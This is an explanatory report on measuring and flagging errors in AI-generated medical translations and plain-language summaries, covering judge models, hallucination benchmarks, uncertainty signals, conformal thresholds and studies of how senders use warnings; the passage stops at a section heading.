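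Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) describe a harder test in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. They altered the source reports instead of planting errors in the summaries. The changes, such as "substantial" to "small", came from a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. Six models then summarized 300 original reports and the altered versions, and GPT-5 judged whether each summary of an altered report reflected the changes. This method can produce thousands of test cases without using another model to invent the errors.

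Two trainee radiologists rated 105 of the summaries by the same rules. GPT-5's agreement with them was 0.55 to 0.56 in macro F1, and their agreement with each other was 0.53. Macro F1 gives rare and common ratings equal weight, and a score of 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as much as they agreed with each other, but there was still a lot of disagreement over individual summaries.

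Even with the best summarizer, GPT-5-mini, swapped terms for body parts went undetected in 23.7% of cases and changes in certainty in 22.3%. The software counted a change as missed if the swapped term did not appear in GPT-5's list of differences. This could happen because the summary left out the change, GPT-5 failed to list it, or the summary used plainer words that the software didn't match. A hospital that copies this method should have a person read some of the misses to see which part of the system to fix.

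Newer judges can also miss omissions if their instructions cover only the claims in the summary. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that summarizes mental health records. Its judge gave all 52 test summaries the highest band for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims. A separate count found that about half the medical concepts in the records were missing from the summaries. Many were probably safe to leave out, but the faithfulness ratings did not show whether an important one was missing.

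### When an added explanation is correct

A plain-language summary often has to explain terms that its source doesn't define, and a strict faithfulness check can penalize those explanations. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluates clinical trial summaries written for different audiences by counting how many of their sentences the trial record entails. If a summary for patients correctly explains that atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat, and the record doesn't, the explanation lowers the score as much as an invented side effect would.

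FaReBio's doctors therefore labeled true additions separately. The source did not support 3% to 17% of each model's sentences, but fewer than 5% of any model's sentences were both unsupported and false. Under the guidelines for *PERCS* (2025), a collection of biomedical summaries for different readers, experts use their medical knowledge to mark wrong definitions, synonyms and background information as separate types of error. A hospital can use the same categories when it labels its own test set.

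#### The oncology comparison

Stenzl and colleagues report a striking difference in hallucination rates, the share of a text's facts that its source does not support. A panel of five models put the rate at 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by people and 9.6% for scientific summaries written by models. This doesn't show that people invent four times as much as models, because the two sets of texts differ in several ways:

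| | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Source articles | Cancer articles from *PLOS* and *eLife* journals | Articles on prostate cancer |
| Intended readers | The public | Scientists and doctors |
| Need for added explanation | High | Low |

The panel also checked every fact against only the title and abstract, so if a person writing a plain-language summary took a fact from the body of the article, the panel would have counted it as a hallucination. Stenzl and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ and that explanations added for the public probably account for much of the gap. The models had also written plain-language summaries, which would have been a better comparison with the human ones, though still imperfect because they covered different articles. The fairest test would give people and models the same articles and the same readers, then have experts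 separate false additions from helpful ones.

The study gives better evidence about using a panel of models. When the researchers accepted a fact only if at least four of the five models did, the panel's agreement with human experts was 0.67, compared with 0.43 among the experts. But they chose that cutoff because it gave the best agreement on these facts, so it may do less well on new ones. They calculated the hallucination rates with a different cutoff, under which three models had to reject a fact.

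#### How PlainQAFact checks explanations

You and Guo (2025), in *PLAINQAFACT*, present a score that treats simplifications and explanations differently. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier labels each sentence as a simplification of the source or an added explanation.
2. For an explanation, the software searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, for relevant passages.
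3. It picks out key phrases in the sentence and writes questions to which they are the answers. It then answers the questions from the abstract alone for a simplification, or from the abstract and the retrieved passages for an explanation.
4. It compares each pair of answers and averages the results over all the sentences.

If a summary adds that apixaban "dissolves clots", the software might generate the question "What does apixaban do to clots?" and find a passage explaining that it prevents them from forming. The answers would differ, so the sentence should get a low score. But as with AskQE, one serious error barely lowers the average, so the sender should also check the sentence scores.

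To train and test the software, You and Guo had annotators with biomedical training label 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written summaries. The annotators classed 44% as explanations, about two-thirds of which could not be confirmed from the abstracts. On summaries made up only of explanations, using all the outside references raised the AUC to 81.0, from 72.7 with the abstract alone. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

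The search can also return the wrong passage. For a sentence that correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square, the software retrieved a passage about bandaging skin grafts and identified the patch as a "nonstick dressing". The first step is also uncertain, because the annotators' agreement on what counted as an explanation was only 0.43. If the classifier labels a correct explanation as a simplification, the software does not run a search for it and may mark it as an error.

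#### Planted errors against real ones

You and Guo's results show why a score needs both kinds of test. They had GPT-4o alter every sentence in the 200 summaries to create false versions, and called the combined set PlainFact. They also regrouped FaReBio's sentences into 174 factual and 33 non-factual summaries. The table shows the AUC for four of the checkers.

| Checker | PlainFact (planted errors) | FaReBio (models' own errors) |
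|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 75.7 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 86.4 |

Of these four, the two that did best on the planted errors did worst on the models' own errors. GPT-4o may have detected the planted errors easily because it had written them. A false summary with an error in every sentence also gives any checker many chances to notice one.

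The FaReBio results are much less precise because there were only 33 non-factual summaries. PlainQAFact's 99% confidence interval runs from 48.8 to 82.1, so its true performance could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good. Researchers You and Guo also dispute some of the labels. In one case, the doctors had marked a statement about an artery as false although it was in the source.

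Some of PlainQAFact's failures on this set were real, however. One summary cut off a range of results so that it ended in "0.", and the software generated questions only about who the results applied to, not about the numbers. You and Guo warn that it can overlook wrong numbers, so it is a poor choice for checking doses.

QuestEval had flagged 97% of the sentences in the original FaReBio study, but here it ranked the summaries better than the other scores did. It may have flagged so many sentences partly because of the cutoff for raising an alert. Before rejecting a score, a hospital can try a different cutoff on one set of labeled texts and confirm the result on another.

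### The SimpleText competitions

CLEF's *SimpleText*, a yearly competition on simplifying scientific text, includes a task on detecting hallucinations. In 2025, teams had to identify spurious sentences, both with and without access to the source text, and classify distortions in simplified sentences. The *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2 Identify and Avoid Hallucination* (2025) reports that software could detect errors "with high accuracy", even without the source.

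The combined system in Marturi and Elwazzan's entry had an F1 of 0.95, but putting every sentence in the largest category would have scored about the same. The system's AUC, which doesn't reward this shortcut, was only 68 on a scale of 100. It did worse at identifying specific kinds of distortion, with F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.37 for problems with fluency, alignment, information and simplification. A sender would need to know the kind of distortion, because "information is missing" is a more useful alert than "this sentence looks wrong".

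In 2026 the organizers used five categories of error: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) reports that the top team, AIIR Lab, reached a macro F1 of 0.820 for detecting errors and an accuracy of 82.7% for classifying them. Condrey's own system, which used an entailment model trained on 350,000 labeled pairs of source and sentence, scored 0.808 and 80.4%.

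These results look much better than those from 2025, but the categories and measures changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much detection improved. The 2026 task was also about unwanted text. Errors tended to cluster near the end of a document, and some left obvious traces, such as a sentence that repeats itself or begins "As an AI". An exception missing from the output leaves no such trace and has no category of its own. A hospital could use a detector like this to catch broken output, but would need another check for omissions.

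### Where the 33% to 60% figure comes from

In November 2026, Voss reported in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that language models hallucinate in 33% to nearly 60% of translations. The figures come from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, in which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test called HalloMTBench. They chose its sentences because models had already mistranslated them.

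The researchers took about 4 million English sentences from general text collections and had four models translate each into another language, producing 16 million translations. Three LLM judges looked for hallucinations, and professional linguists confirmed and classified those the judges found. The remaining 5,435 cases make up the test. Seventeen models then translated the source sentences from these cases again, and most hallucinated in 33% to 58% of them. The worst, a small model named Seed-X-PPO-7B, hallucinated in 84%.

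On the original collection, the researchers found the highest rate among very short texts, at about 0.24%. Across all 16 million translations, the confirmed cases amount to:

$$\frac{5{,}435}{16{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

That is roughly one in 3,000, although the judges may have missed some. The 33% figure measures how often models fail on sentences that had already caused a failure, so it is useful for comparing models but almost useless for estimating how often they would fail on a typical letter. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes natural translation hallucinations as "very rare", and its researchers had to translate huge amounts of text to collect enough examples.

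Wu and colleagues counted only text in the wrong language, untranslated text, repetition and invented additions, so the low rate does not mean that medical translations are safe. A patient would notice many of these errors. The test has no category for an omitted warning or a reversed instruction, such as telling a patient to keep taking a drug they should stop. The 11 target languages included none for which models have little training text, and the sentences did not come from discharge notes. So neither 33% nor 0.03% can replace the error rates that professional translators found in hospital instructions.

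The judges' reported accuracy also doesn't measure how many hallucinations they missed, because the test contained only translations that the same three judges had already flagged. On those translations, they agreed with the linguists in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error.

### When judge and writer are related

A judge model may overlook errors by a model with similar training because it would make the same ones. It may also rate that model's output higher for its style. Suppose two systems each make errors in 10% of their sentences, and the judge detects 60% of the errors made by the first but only 40% of those made by the second, whose training resembles its own. The measured error rates would be 6% and 4%, and the second system would appear to make a third fewer errors.

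This problem could affect several of these studies. In Stenzl and colleagues' study, all five judges were among the ten models that wrote the summaries. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged translations for HalloMTBench and were among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. In the radiology study, Paschali and colleagues excluded GPT-5 from the summarizers so that it would not judge itself, but it gave its highest scores to GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same developer.

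GPT-5-mini may have written the best summaries, or GPT-5 may have scored it more leniently than the other models. The human ratings can't show which, because the radiologists rated only GPT-5-mini's summaries.

Direct evidence that judges favor their own summaries is mixed. The introduction to the FaReBio paper describes this tendency, but the results section reports no strong evidence of it. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 rated most of their own sentences as faithful, and most of each other's. A hospital can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different developer, but different models can still share training data and miss the same errors. The hospital should therefore have experts mark errors from each system it is comparing, then check whether the judge detects a similar share of each system's errors.

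### Weaker judging in some languages

A model that judges summaries well in Spanish may do little better than guessing in a language with less training text. Sheth and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-235B whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. With a simple prompt, its balanced accuracy was 77.9% in Spanish and 54.7% in Amharic. Guessing would give 50% in either language. A checklist trained on English verdicts raised these figures to 85.5% in Spanish and 64.7% in Amharic.

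Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful texts detected and the share of faithful texts passed. To see what these figures could mean in practice, suppose the judge raised false alarms on 5% of faithful texts in both languages:

| Language and method | Balanced accuracy | Implied detection rate | Errors found out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, simple prompt | 77.9% | 61% | 12 |
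| Spanish, checklist | 85.5% | 76% | 15 |
| Amharic, simple prompt | 54.7% | 14% | 3 |
| Amharic, checklist | 64.7% | 34% | 7 |

The real false alarm rates may differ, and results from news summaries may not apply to discharge letters. But a hospital could use the same model and prompt in two languages and find most of the errors in one but miss most of them in the other. If it compared the number of alerts, the Amharic texts might look safer than the Spanish ones because the judge had found fewer of their errors. A hospital therefore needs texts marked by experts in each language before it can interpret a low number of alerts, and those experts are hardest to find for the languages in which the judge most needs checking.

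## Finding the passages a model is unsure of

A flag is a mark or note that a passage may not match the source, so a nurse doesn't have to search the whole letter. Software can flag passages where a model shows signs of uncertainty. But models often show uncertainty about harmless choices of wording, and they can make serious errors without showing any.

### Three reasons to flag a passage

A source can be ambiguous, a model can lack knowledge of a term or language, or the target wording can be too coarse for a distinction in the source. These invented examples need different flags:

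| Reason | Source | Rewrite | Useful flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous source | Call us if you have a fever or vomiting that lasts more than a day. | A translation that tells the patient to wait a day before calling about either | For the doctor: "Should the patient call about a fever at once, or only after a day?" |
| Missing knowledge | Strip the drain tubing twice a day. | A translation that tells the patient to remove the tubing twice a day | For a medical translator: "Check 'strip', which may mean squeezing along the tube to clear it." |
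| Wording too coarse | Stop the anticoagulant but continue the antiplatelet drug. | Stop your blood thinner. | For the doctor: "Patients may call both drugs blood thinners. Which one should they stop?" |

A better model could fix the second problem but not the first, because only the doctor knows what the doctor meant. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) argues more generally that, without more context, no single translation of an ambiguous sentence is guaranteed to be correct, so a model should be uncertain.

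In the third case, the model may have interpreted the source correctly and chosen "blood thinner" with high confidence. A sender who relies only on signs of uncertainty could miss the problem, so the sender also needs to check directly that every drug in the source has its own name in the rewrite.

### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model is translating "Take 1 tab BID" into Spanish. (BID is a Latin abbreviation for "twice a day".) After *Tome una tableta*, it gives a probability of 0.6 to *dos*, which begins *dos veces al día* (twice a day), and 0.4 to *cada*, which begins *cada dos días* (every two days). Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

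$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = -(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4) \approx 0.97$$

If the model gave one word a probability of 1, the entropy would be 0. The uncertainty shows up only at the word *dos*, because *veces al día* is almost certain to follow it. A score averaged over the whole letter would hide this uncertainty.

A harmless choice between synonyms can also produce high entropy. If the model had given *tableta* and *pastilla*, two words for a tablet, a probability of 0.5 each earlier in the translation, the entropy at that point would be 1. Software that flagged the word with the highest entropy would then direct the nurse to the synonym instead of the dose.

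*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared such signals with errors that people had marked or corrected. The best signal came from running a translation model ten times with random parts switched off and measuring how much each word's probability changed. On encyclopedia texts in six languages, it had an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for random scores. Average precision measures how well a score ranks wrong words above correct ones. Word probabilities therefore give some indication of errors, but not enough to show that a passage is safe to send. Many commercial translation tools also don't show users these probabilities.

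### Disagreement among sampled rewrites

A sender can get around the problem of synonyms by asking for several translations and comparing their meanings. Here are five invented translations of the same instruction:

| Sample | Translation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tome una tableta dos veces al día. | Twice a day |
| 2 | Tome una pastilla dos veces al día. | Twice a day |
| 3 | Tome un comprimido cada dos días. | Every two days |
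| 4 | Tome una tableta dos veces por día. | Twice a day |
| 5 | Tome una pastilla cada dos días. | Every two days |

All five are worded differently, but they have only two meanings. Software can group them by checking whether each pair has the same meaning, then calculate the entropy of the groups instead of the words, which is called semantic entropy. With a split of three to two it is again 0.97, and it would be 0 if all five had the same meaning, however varied the wording.

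The software should flag the dose and show both meanings rather than choose one by majority vote, because the majority is right here but could as easily have been wrong. A patient who takes a tablet twice a day takes 14 a week, while one who takes it every two days takes three or four.

Five matching translations could also all be wrong, because the same model produced them with the same gaps in its knowledge. If a model misreads an abbreviation 95% of the time, the chance that five samples all contain the same misreading is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An error in the source can have the same effect. The typing error "low back stain", from the early test of Google Translate, could easily produce five matching translations about a patch or a spot.

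#### When agreement hides an ambiguity

Chat models are especially likely to give the same answer when asked repeatedly. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models translate short Chinese phrases into English 50 times each. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows how often two sizes of the model Qwen3 chose each meaning, before and after training to follow instructions. The remaining translations had other meanings or were of poor quality.

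| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B, before | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B, after | 0% | 100% |

After training, the two models each gave the same meaning every time, but their meanings were opposite. A sender who repeatedly sampled only one model would have seen no sign of ambiguity, while comparing a single translation from each would have revealed it. Across the whole collection, translations varied more for ambiguous phrases than for unambiguous ones, but training the models to follow instructions narrowed the difference.

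Asking a model directly whether a phrase is ambiguous worked poorly. The best of 12 models was right on 63% of 5,712 phrases, compared with 58% for answering "no" every time. Step-by-step reasoning made most models' answers more balanced. But in one case Qwen3 32B found both meanings of a phrase about damaged machinery, dismissed one as less natural, and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous.

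That failure suggests asking the model for a list of possible readings instead of a yes or no, so that the doctor can choose between them. Nobody appears to have tested this on medical instructions. The phrases in the study were very short and had no context, whereas in a real letter the context would often settle the meaning.

### Error spans marked by another model

Quality estimation models check a finished translation, so they can flag a passage even when the translation model was completely confident in it. Some mark error spans, the exact words that seem wrong. But a span such as "no" may occur several times in one letter. In one set of English–German translations, 21% of the marked spans appeared more than once, so Juraska and colleagues trained GemSpanEval to include neighboring words when they are needed to show which occurrence is meant.

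These models can miss most errors at their usual settings. In English–Italian translations, Sarti and colleagues found that two versions of xCOMET marked only 26% and 32% of the words that human editors had changed. They warn that translators who trust the marks to be complete may overlook unmarked errors. The researchers got better results with xCOMET's underlying probabilities than with its yes-or-no marks, because they could lower the threshold for marking a word.

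General-purpose language models have since done much better. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations. They used two of the linguists' marks as references for judging both the software and the third linguist. A flag counted as correct if it overlapped the words the reference linguist had marked.

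| Checker | Severe errors found | Flags marked severe that were right |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with an older prompt (GEMBA-MQM) | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' prompt | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Three models combined | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| Third linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% |

The combined system used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude merged their reports. Combining three runs of a single model found 78.7% of the severe errors, so using different models helped a little more than repeating one. The prompt, which was short and included two examples that several linguists had marked together, mattered more. In tests with GPT-5.2, examples from less carefully marked data made error detection slightly worse than no examples.

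The system could still miss many errors despite its lead over the third linguist. The linguists often disagreed, so all these figures measure agreement with one expert at a time. The 82% also includes severe errors that the system found but rated as minor. Popov and colleagues report that both people and models often rate major errors too low, so a hospital that reviewed only the flags marked severe would catch fewer severe errors.

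The combined system found 54% of major errors in Czech–German translations and 78.5% in English–Italian ones. But only about one in ten of its flags in Italian matched an error the annotators had marked, partly because they had marked far fewer errors than the linguists did in Russian. None of these languages is short of training text, and the texts were not discharge instructions.

### The model's own stated doubt

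The easiest signal to get comes from asking the model how sure it is. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tried five ways of asking two 2024 models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, how sure they were of their translations from English into five languages. In one, the model listed uncertain passages. In the others, it gave each word or token a number from 0 to 1 or a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

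None worked well. The average F1 for finding wrong tokens ranged from 0.10 to 0.17. Word probabilities and entropy scored 0.12 to 0.13, and random guessing scored about 0.05. Errors were rare in these translations, which keeps F1 low, but a sender would still get many false alarms and miss many errors. Both models also gave only multiples of 0.1, so their numbers were less precise than they looked.

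The models' stated doubts were almost unrelated to their word probabilities. Combining the two might therefore catch more errors than either alone, but the study did not test this.

GPT-5.4 was also asked about a translation in the Russian study, and it did much better. Its prompt asked for specific errors, with examples, instead of a level of confidence. The model was also newer and the studies measured different things, so the gap can't be credited to the prompt alone. Still, asking a model which words have the wrong meaning, and why, is probably more useful than asking how sure it is.

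#### Why tests on factual questions are a poor guide

Marashian and colleagues note that most research on stated confidence uses factual questions. These test whether the model has the right answer, but a rewrite has to match its source. Suppose a doctor prescribes apixaban once a day for an unusual reason, and the model changes this to the usual twice a day. The model could be highly confident that twice a day is normal, and that confidence might have caused the error.

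Models also have trouble putting a known level of doubt into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose from fixed lists of phrases, such as "likely" or "highly uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices did not reliably follow the size of the numbers, especially for uncertainty, and giving them the exact values did not solve the problem. Although this study did not test rewriting either, it is a good reason for software to word flags by a fixed rule instead of leaving the wording to a model.

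### Setting a threshold

Most of these signals produce a score, so someone has to choose the cutoff for flagging a passage. The default is often a poor choice. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested trained faithfulness scores on medical summaries at the usual cutoff of 0.5. In five of seven tests, more than 15% of the summaries contained an unsupported sentence that the score had not flagged.

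A hospital can choose a better threshold by using its own expert-marked letters. In an invented example, scores run from 0 (no support in the source) to 1 (full support), and the hospital has 99 letters that each contain at least one harmful error.

| Flag sentences scoring | Letters with a missed harmful error | Bound for the next letter | Sentences flagged per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 14 | 15% | 2 |
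| 0.6 or less | 9 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.8 or less | 3 | 4% | 9 |

The third column comes from conformal prediction, a method for choosing thresholds with a bounded error rate. If $n$ is the number of letters, $m$ the number with a missed error and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable rate of misses, the hospital picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

$$\frac{m + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

For a limit of 10%, the threshold is 0.6, which misses nine of the 99 letters, because (9 + 1) / (99 + 1) is exactly 10%. The extra 1 stands for the next letter, which could also be a miss. If that letter comes from the same mix as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked from easiest to hardest to catch. The threshold would miss it in at most ten of those places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

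The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 10% of future letters with a harmful error will contain one that goes unflagged. It doesn't apply to any particular letter. It is also an average over all the samples of 99 that the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky sample could produce a threshold that misses more.

#### How many errors to catch

No study establishes what share of harmful errors a hospital should catch. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 letters a year and 500 contain a harmful error. Catching the errors in 90% of those 500 letters leaves 50 patients with an unflagged error, and catching them in 99% leaves five. A target of 95% is a reasonable minimum for errors that could seriously injure someone, and the target can be lower for errors that would only cause a delay. If meeting the target means flagging most of every letter, a person should read the whole letter.

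A lower limit on missed errors requires more letters in which experts have marked errors. Even if the score misses none of them, the formula requires at least 19 such letters for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. If one letter in 20 contains a harmful error, experts would have to read about 2,000 random letters to find 99. Planting errors would take less work, but the guarantee would then apply only to planted errors, which are often easier to detect than real ones.

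The hospital should leave letters without errors out of the calculation, even though including them would save effort. If nine of 99 randomly chosen letters contained a harmful error, software that never flagged anything would miss all nine, about 9% of the letters, and still meet the 10% limit.

A threshold also can't make a poor translation system safe. Suppose a hospital sends some letters without correction and withholds the rest, and wants at most a share $\alpha$ of those it sends to contain a harmful error. If a share $\mu$ of all its letters contain one, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that the hospital must withhold at least:

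$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

In the Seattle study, 24% of the AI's Spanish instruction sets and 97% of its Somali sets had a clinically impactful error. To keep such errors to 5% of the sets it releases, the hospital would have to withhold at least 20% of the Spanish sets and 97% of the Somali ones, even if a score perfectly identified the sets with errors. Real scores are imperfect, so it would have to withhold more.

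### Results on medical summaries

Bedi and colleagues tested this approach on five kinds of medical text, including doctor–patient conversations, X-ray reports and discharge records. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5-mini rated each sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The researchers averaged the five ratings to score the sentence. They set score thresholds for flagging sentences so that at most 15% of all summaries, including those without errors, would contain an unsupported sentence that was not flagged.

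The software flagged 8% to 24% of the summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Rejecting whole summaries to meet the same limit would have discarded 28% to 84% of them, so flagging sentences kept far more usable text.

However, GPT-5 had decided which sentences were unsupported, and it may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed labels for errors that GPT-5-mini tended to miss, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged error rose to 27%, above the 15% limit. A check against doctors' labels was more reassuring, as the software flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that two clinicians had marked as unsupported. But that check covered only 46 documents, and the researchers had also used most of them to set the thresholds.

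Omissions were much harder to flag efficiently. To catch about 90% of them, the software had to highlight between 26% and 72% of the source sentences, which for the longest records meant about 236 sentences per patient. Even a weak score can meet the guarantee if the software flags nearly everything, and one small model, Qwen3.5 4B, flagged every summary sentence in the two sets where the researchers tried it. A vendor that advertises a guarantee should also report how much text a person has to check.

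Published tests of these signals cover translation and summarization, but none appears to cover simplification. The results may not carry over, because two good simplifications can differ in content as well as wording. For example, if three of five simplifications define atrial fibrillation and two don't, all five may be faithful, so the disagreement is a weaker sign of a problem than it would be in a translation.

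### Why the guarantee can fail

The guarantee depends on new letters coming from the same mix as the marked ones. Even then, it holds only on average and can hide failures in a smaller group. Suppose 90% of a hospital's letters with harmful errors are in Spanish and 10% are in Somali. If the software misses the errors in 7% of these Spanish letters and 37% of the Somali ones, the overall miss rate is 10%, which meets the hospital's target.

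Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, found this pattern in real data from 16 language pairs. They used conformal prediction to put around an automatic quality score a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. The range met this target overall, but with one common way of estimating uncertainty, it contained the rating only 81% of the time for Tamil–English. For the worst translations, the figure fell below 50%.

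Setting a separate threshold for each language pair brought every pair to between 88% and 92%. Grouping translations by quality helped much less, because the software had to estimate which new translations were bad, and its estimates for those already tended to be wrong.

Tests on factual questions show similar gaps. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested sets of possible answers that were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of questions. The sets met that target overall, but for Arabic surgery questions they contained the right answer only 78% of the time. The test involved no rewriting, but a threshold set on letters from all hospital departments could similarly miss its target on letters from the surgical ward.

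The guarantee doesn't apply to a language that wasn't in the marked sample. A score of 0.7 might usually mean a good translation in Spanish but a bad one in Somali. The meaning of a score can also change between short templates and long free-text notes, and Bedi and colleagues found their thresholds less reliable when applied to documents of a different type or length. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024), which adapts conformal methods to changing data, warns that users can't know in advance whether the loss of protection will be serious.

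A hospital therefore needs newly marked letters for each language and type of document, and again whenever it changes the translation model or the score. A small number can be enough for a loose target. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) stayed within one percentage point of its targets, on average, with 100 labeled examples from each of seven datasets. But Zerva and Martins suggest about 1,000 for most purposes, and few hospitals could collect that many marked letters in Somali. Without enough marked letters, the hospital can still use flags to help a translator find errors, but it can't treat an unflagged letter as safe to send.

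## Showing warnings to senders and readers

A warning prevents harm only if it leads the person who sees it to make a better decision. That person may not know how to interpret an accurate warning, or may abandon a correct decision because of an inaccurate one.

### How to test a warning

The test needs rewrites that experts have labeled as safe or unsafe to send. Participants decide whether to send each one, see the warning, and decide again. In this invented example, a nurse who can't read Spanish judges five translations. The number after each decision is the nurse's confidence in it, from 1 to 5.

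| Experts' label | Before the warning | After the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Send (4) | Send (5) | Right both times |
| Safe | Withhold (2) | Send (4) | Correct change |
| Unsafe | Send (3) | Withhold (4) | Correct change |
| Unsafe | Withhold (2) | Send (5) | Harmful change and missed error |
| Unsafe | Send (3) | Send (3) | Missed error |

The nurse judged two of the five translations correctly before the warning and three after it, so accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. But the nurse sent two of the three unsafe translations, as many as before. A study should therefore count correct changes, harmful changes and missed errors (unsafe rewrites that people send after seeing the warning), as well as accuracy.

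The goal is appropriate reliance, which means using a rewrite when it is good enough and rejecting it when it is not. Researchers often measure this with confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \frac{c_i}{5}$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $c_i$ is the confidence in each, and $s_i$ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 1. The nurse's scores are:

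$$\text{before} = \frac{4 - 2 - 3 + 2 - 3}{5 \times 5} = -0.08, \qquad \text{after} = \frac{5 + 4 + 4 - 5 - 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.20$$

CWA can also rise when decisions don't improve. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 if their confidence is always 3, and 0.16 if it is always 4. A warning that made this person more confident but no more accurate would therefore look like an improvement.

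### Four kinds of feedback for senders

*Should I Share this Translation?* used this before-and-after design with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The researchers excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information for a neighbor. Five bilingual annotators had supplied the labels, and by majority vote ten translations were safe to share and ten needed review. After a first decision based on the English and Spanish alone, each participant saw one of four kinds of feedback:

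- Error highlights, which marked suspect words in the Spanish and used color to show severity.
- A short explanation of the translation's quality, written in English by Llama 3 70B.
- A backtranslation into English by Google Translate.
- A question table, which used AskQE to show answers from the English source beside answers from the backtranslation, with colors to show whether they matched.

The table gives the results for about 360 decisions per group. The percentages beside the harmful changes are what the researchers call over-reliance.

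| Feedback | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct changes | Harmful changes | Unsafe translations accepted after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 (7.8%) | 31% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 (7.2%) | 38% |
| Model explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 (13.3%) | 32% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 (10.0%) | 45% |

The group that saw the question table had the highest final accuracy, but it was also the most accurate before it saw any feedback. Backtranslation improved accuracy by about as much (11.3 points, against 10.6 for the question table), and the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Backtranslations are also easier to get, since anyone with a translation app can make one.

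Model explanations corrected as many decisions as the question table but caused many more harmful changes, 48 in total. In 31 of these, the participant decided to withhold a safe translation. In the other 17, they decided to send an unsafe one, about as many as with backtranslation (16). So the extra mistakes mostly caused unnecessary reviews, which are less serious than a wrong instruction. Participants rated the explanations as helpful as the question table, at 4.39 out of 5, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference.

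#### Why highlights helped least

Error highlights were the only type of feedback that did not significantly improve accuracy. They marked words in Spanish, which the participants couldn't read, so participants could trust or ignore a red word but couldn't judge whether it was wrong. One complained that the highlights didn't give the meaning of the marked words. The other types of feedback all provided some English, and backtranslation and the question table also let participants compare that English with the source.

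When the software, xCOMET, found nothing to mark, the screen showed "AI did not detect any errors". A sender could easily take that as approval, but xCOMET has missed most of the errors in some other tests.

#### Why unsafe translations were harder to recognize

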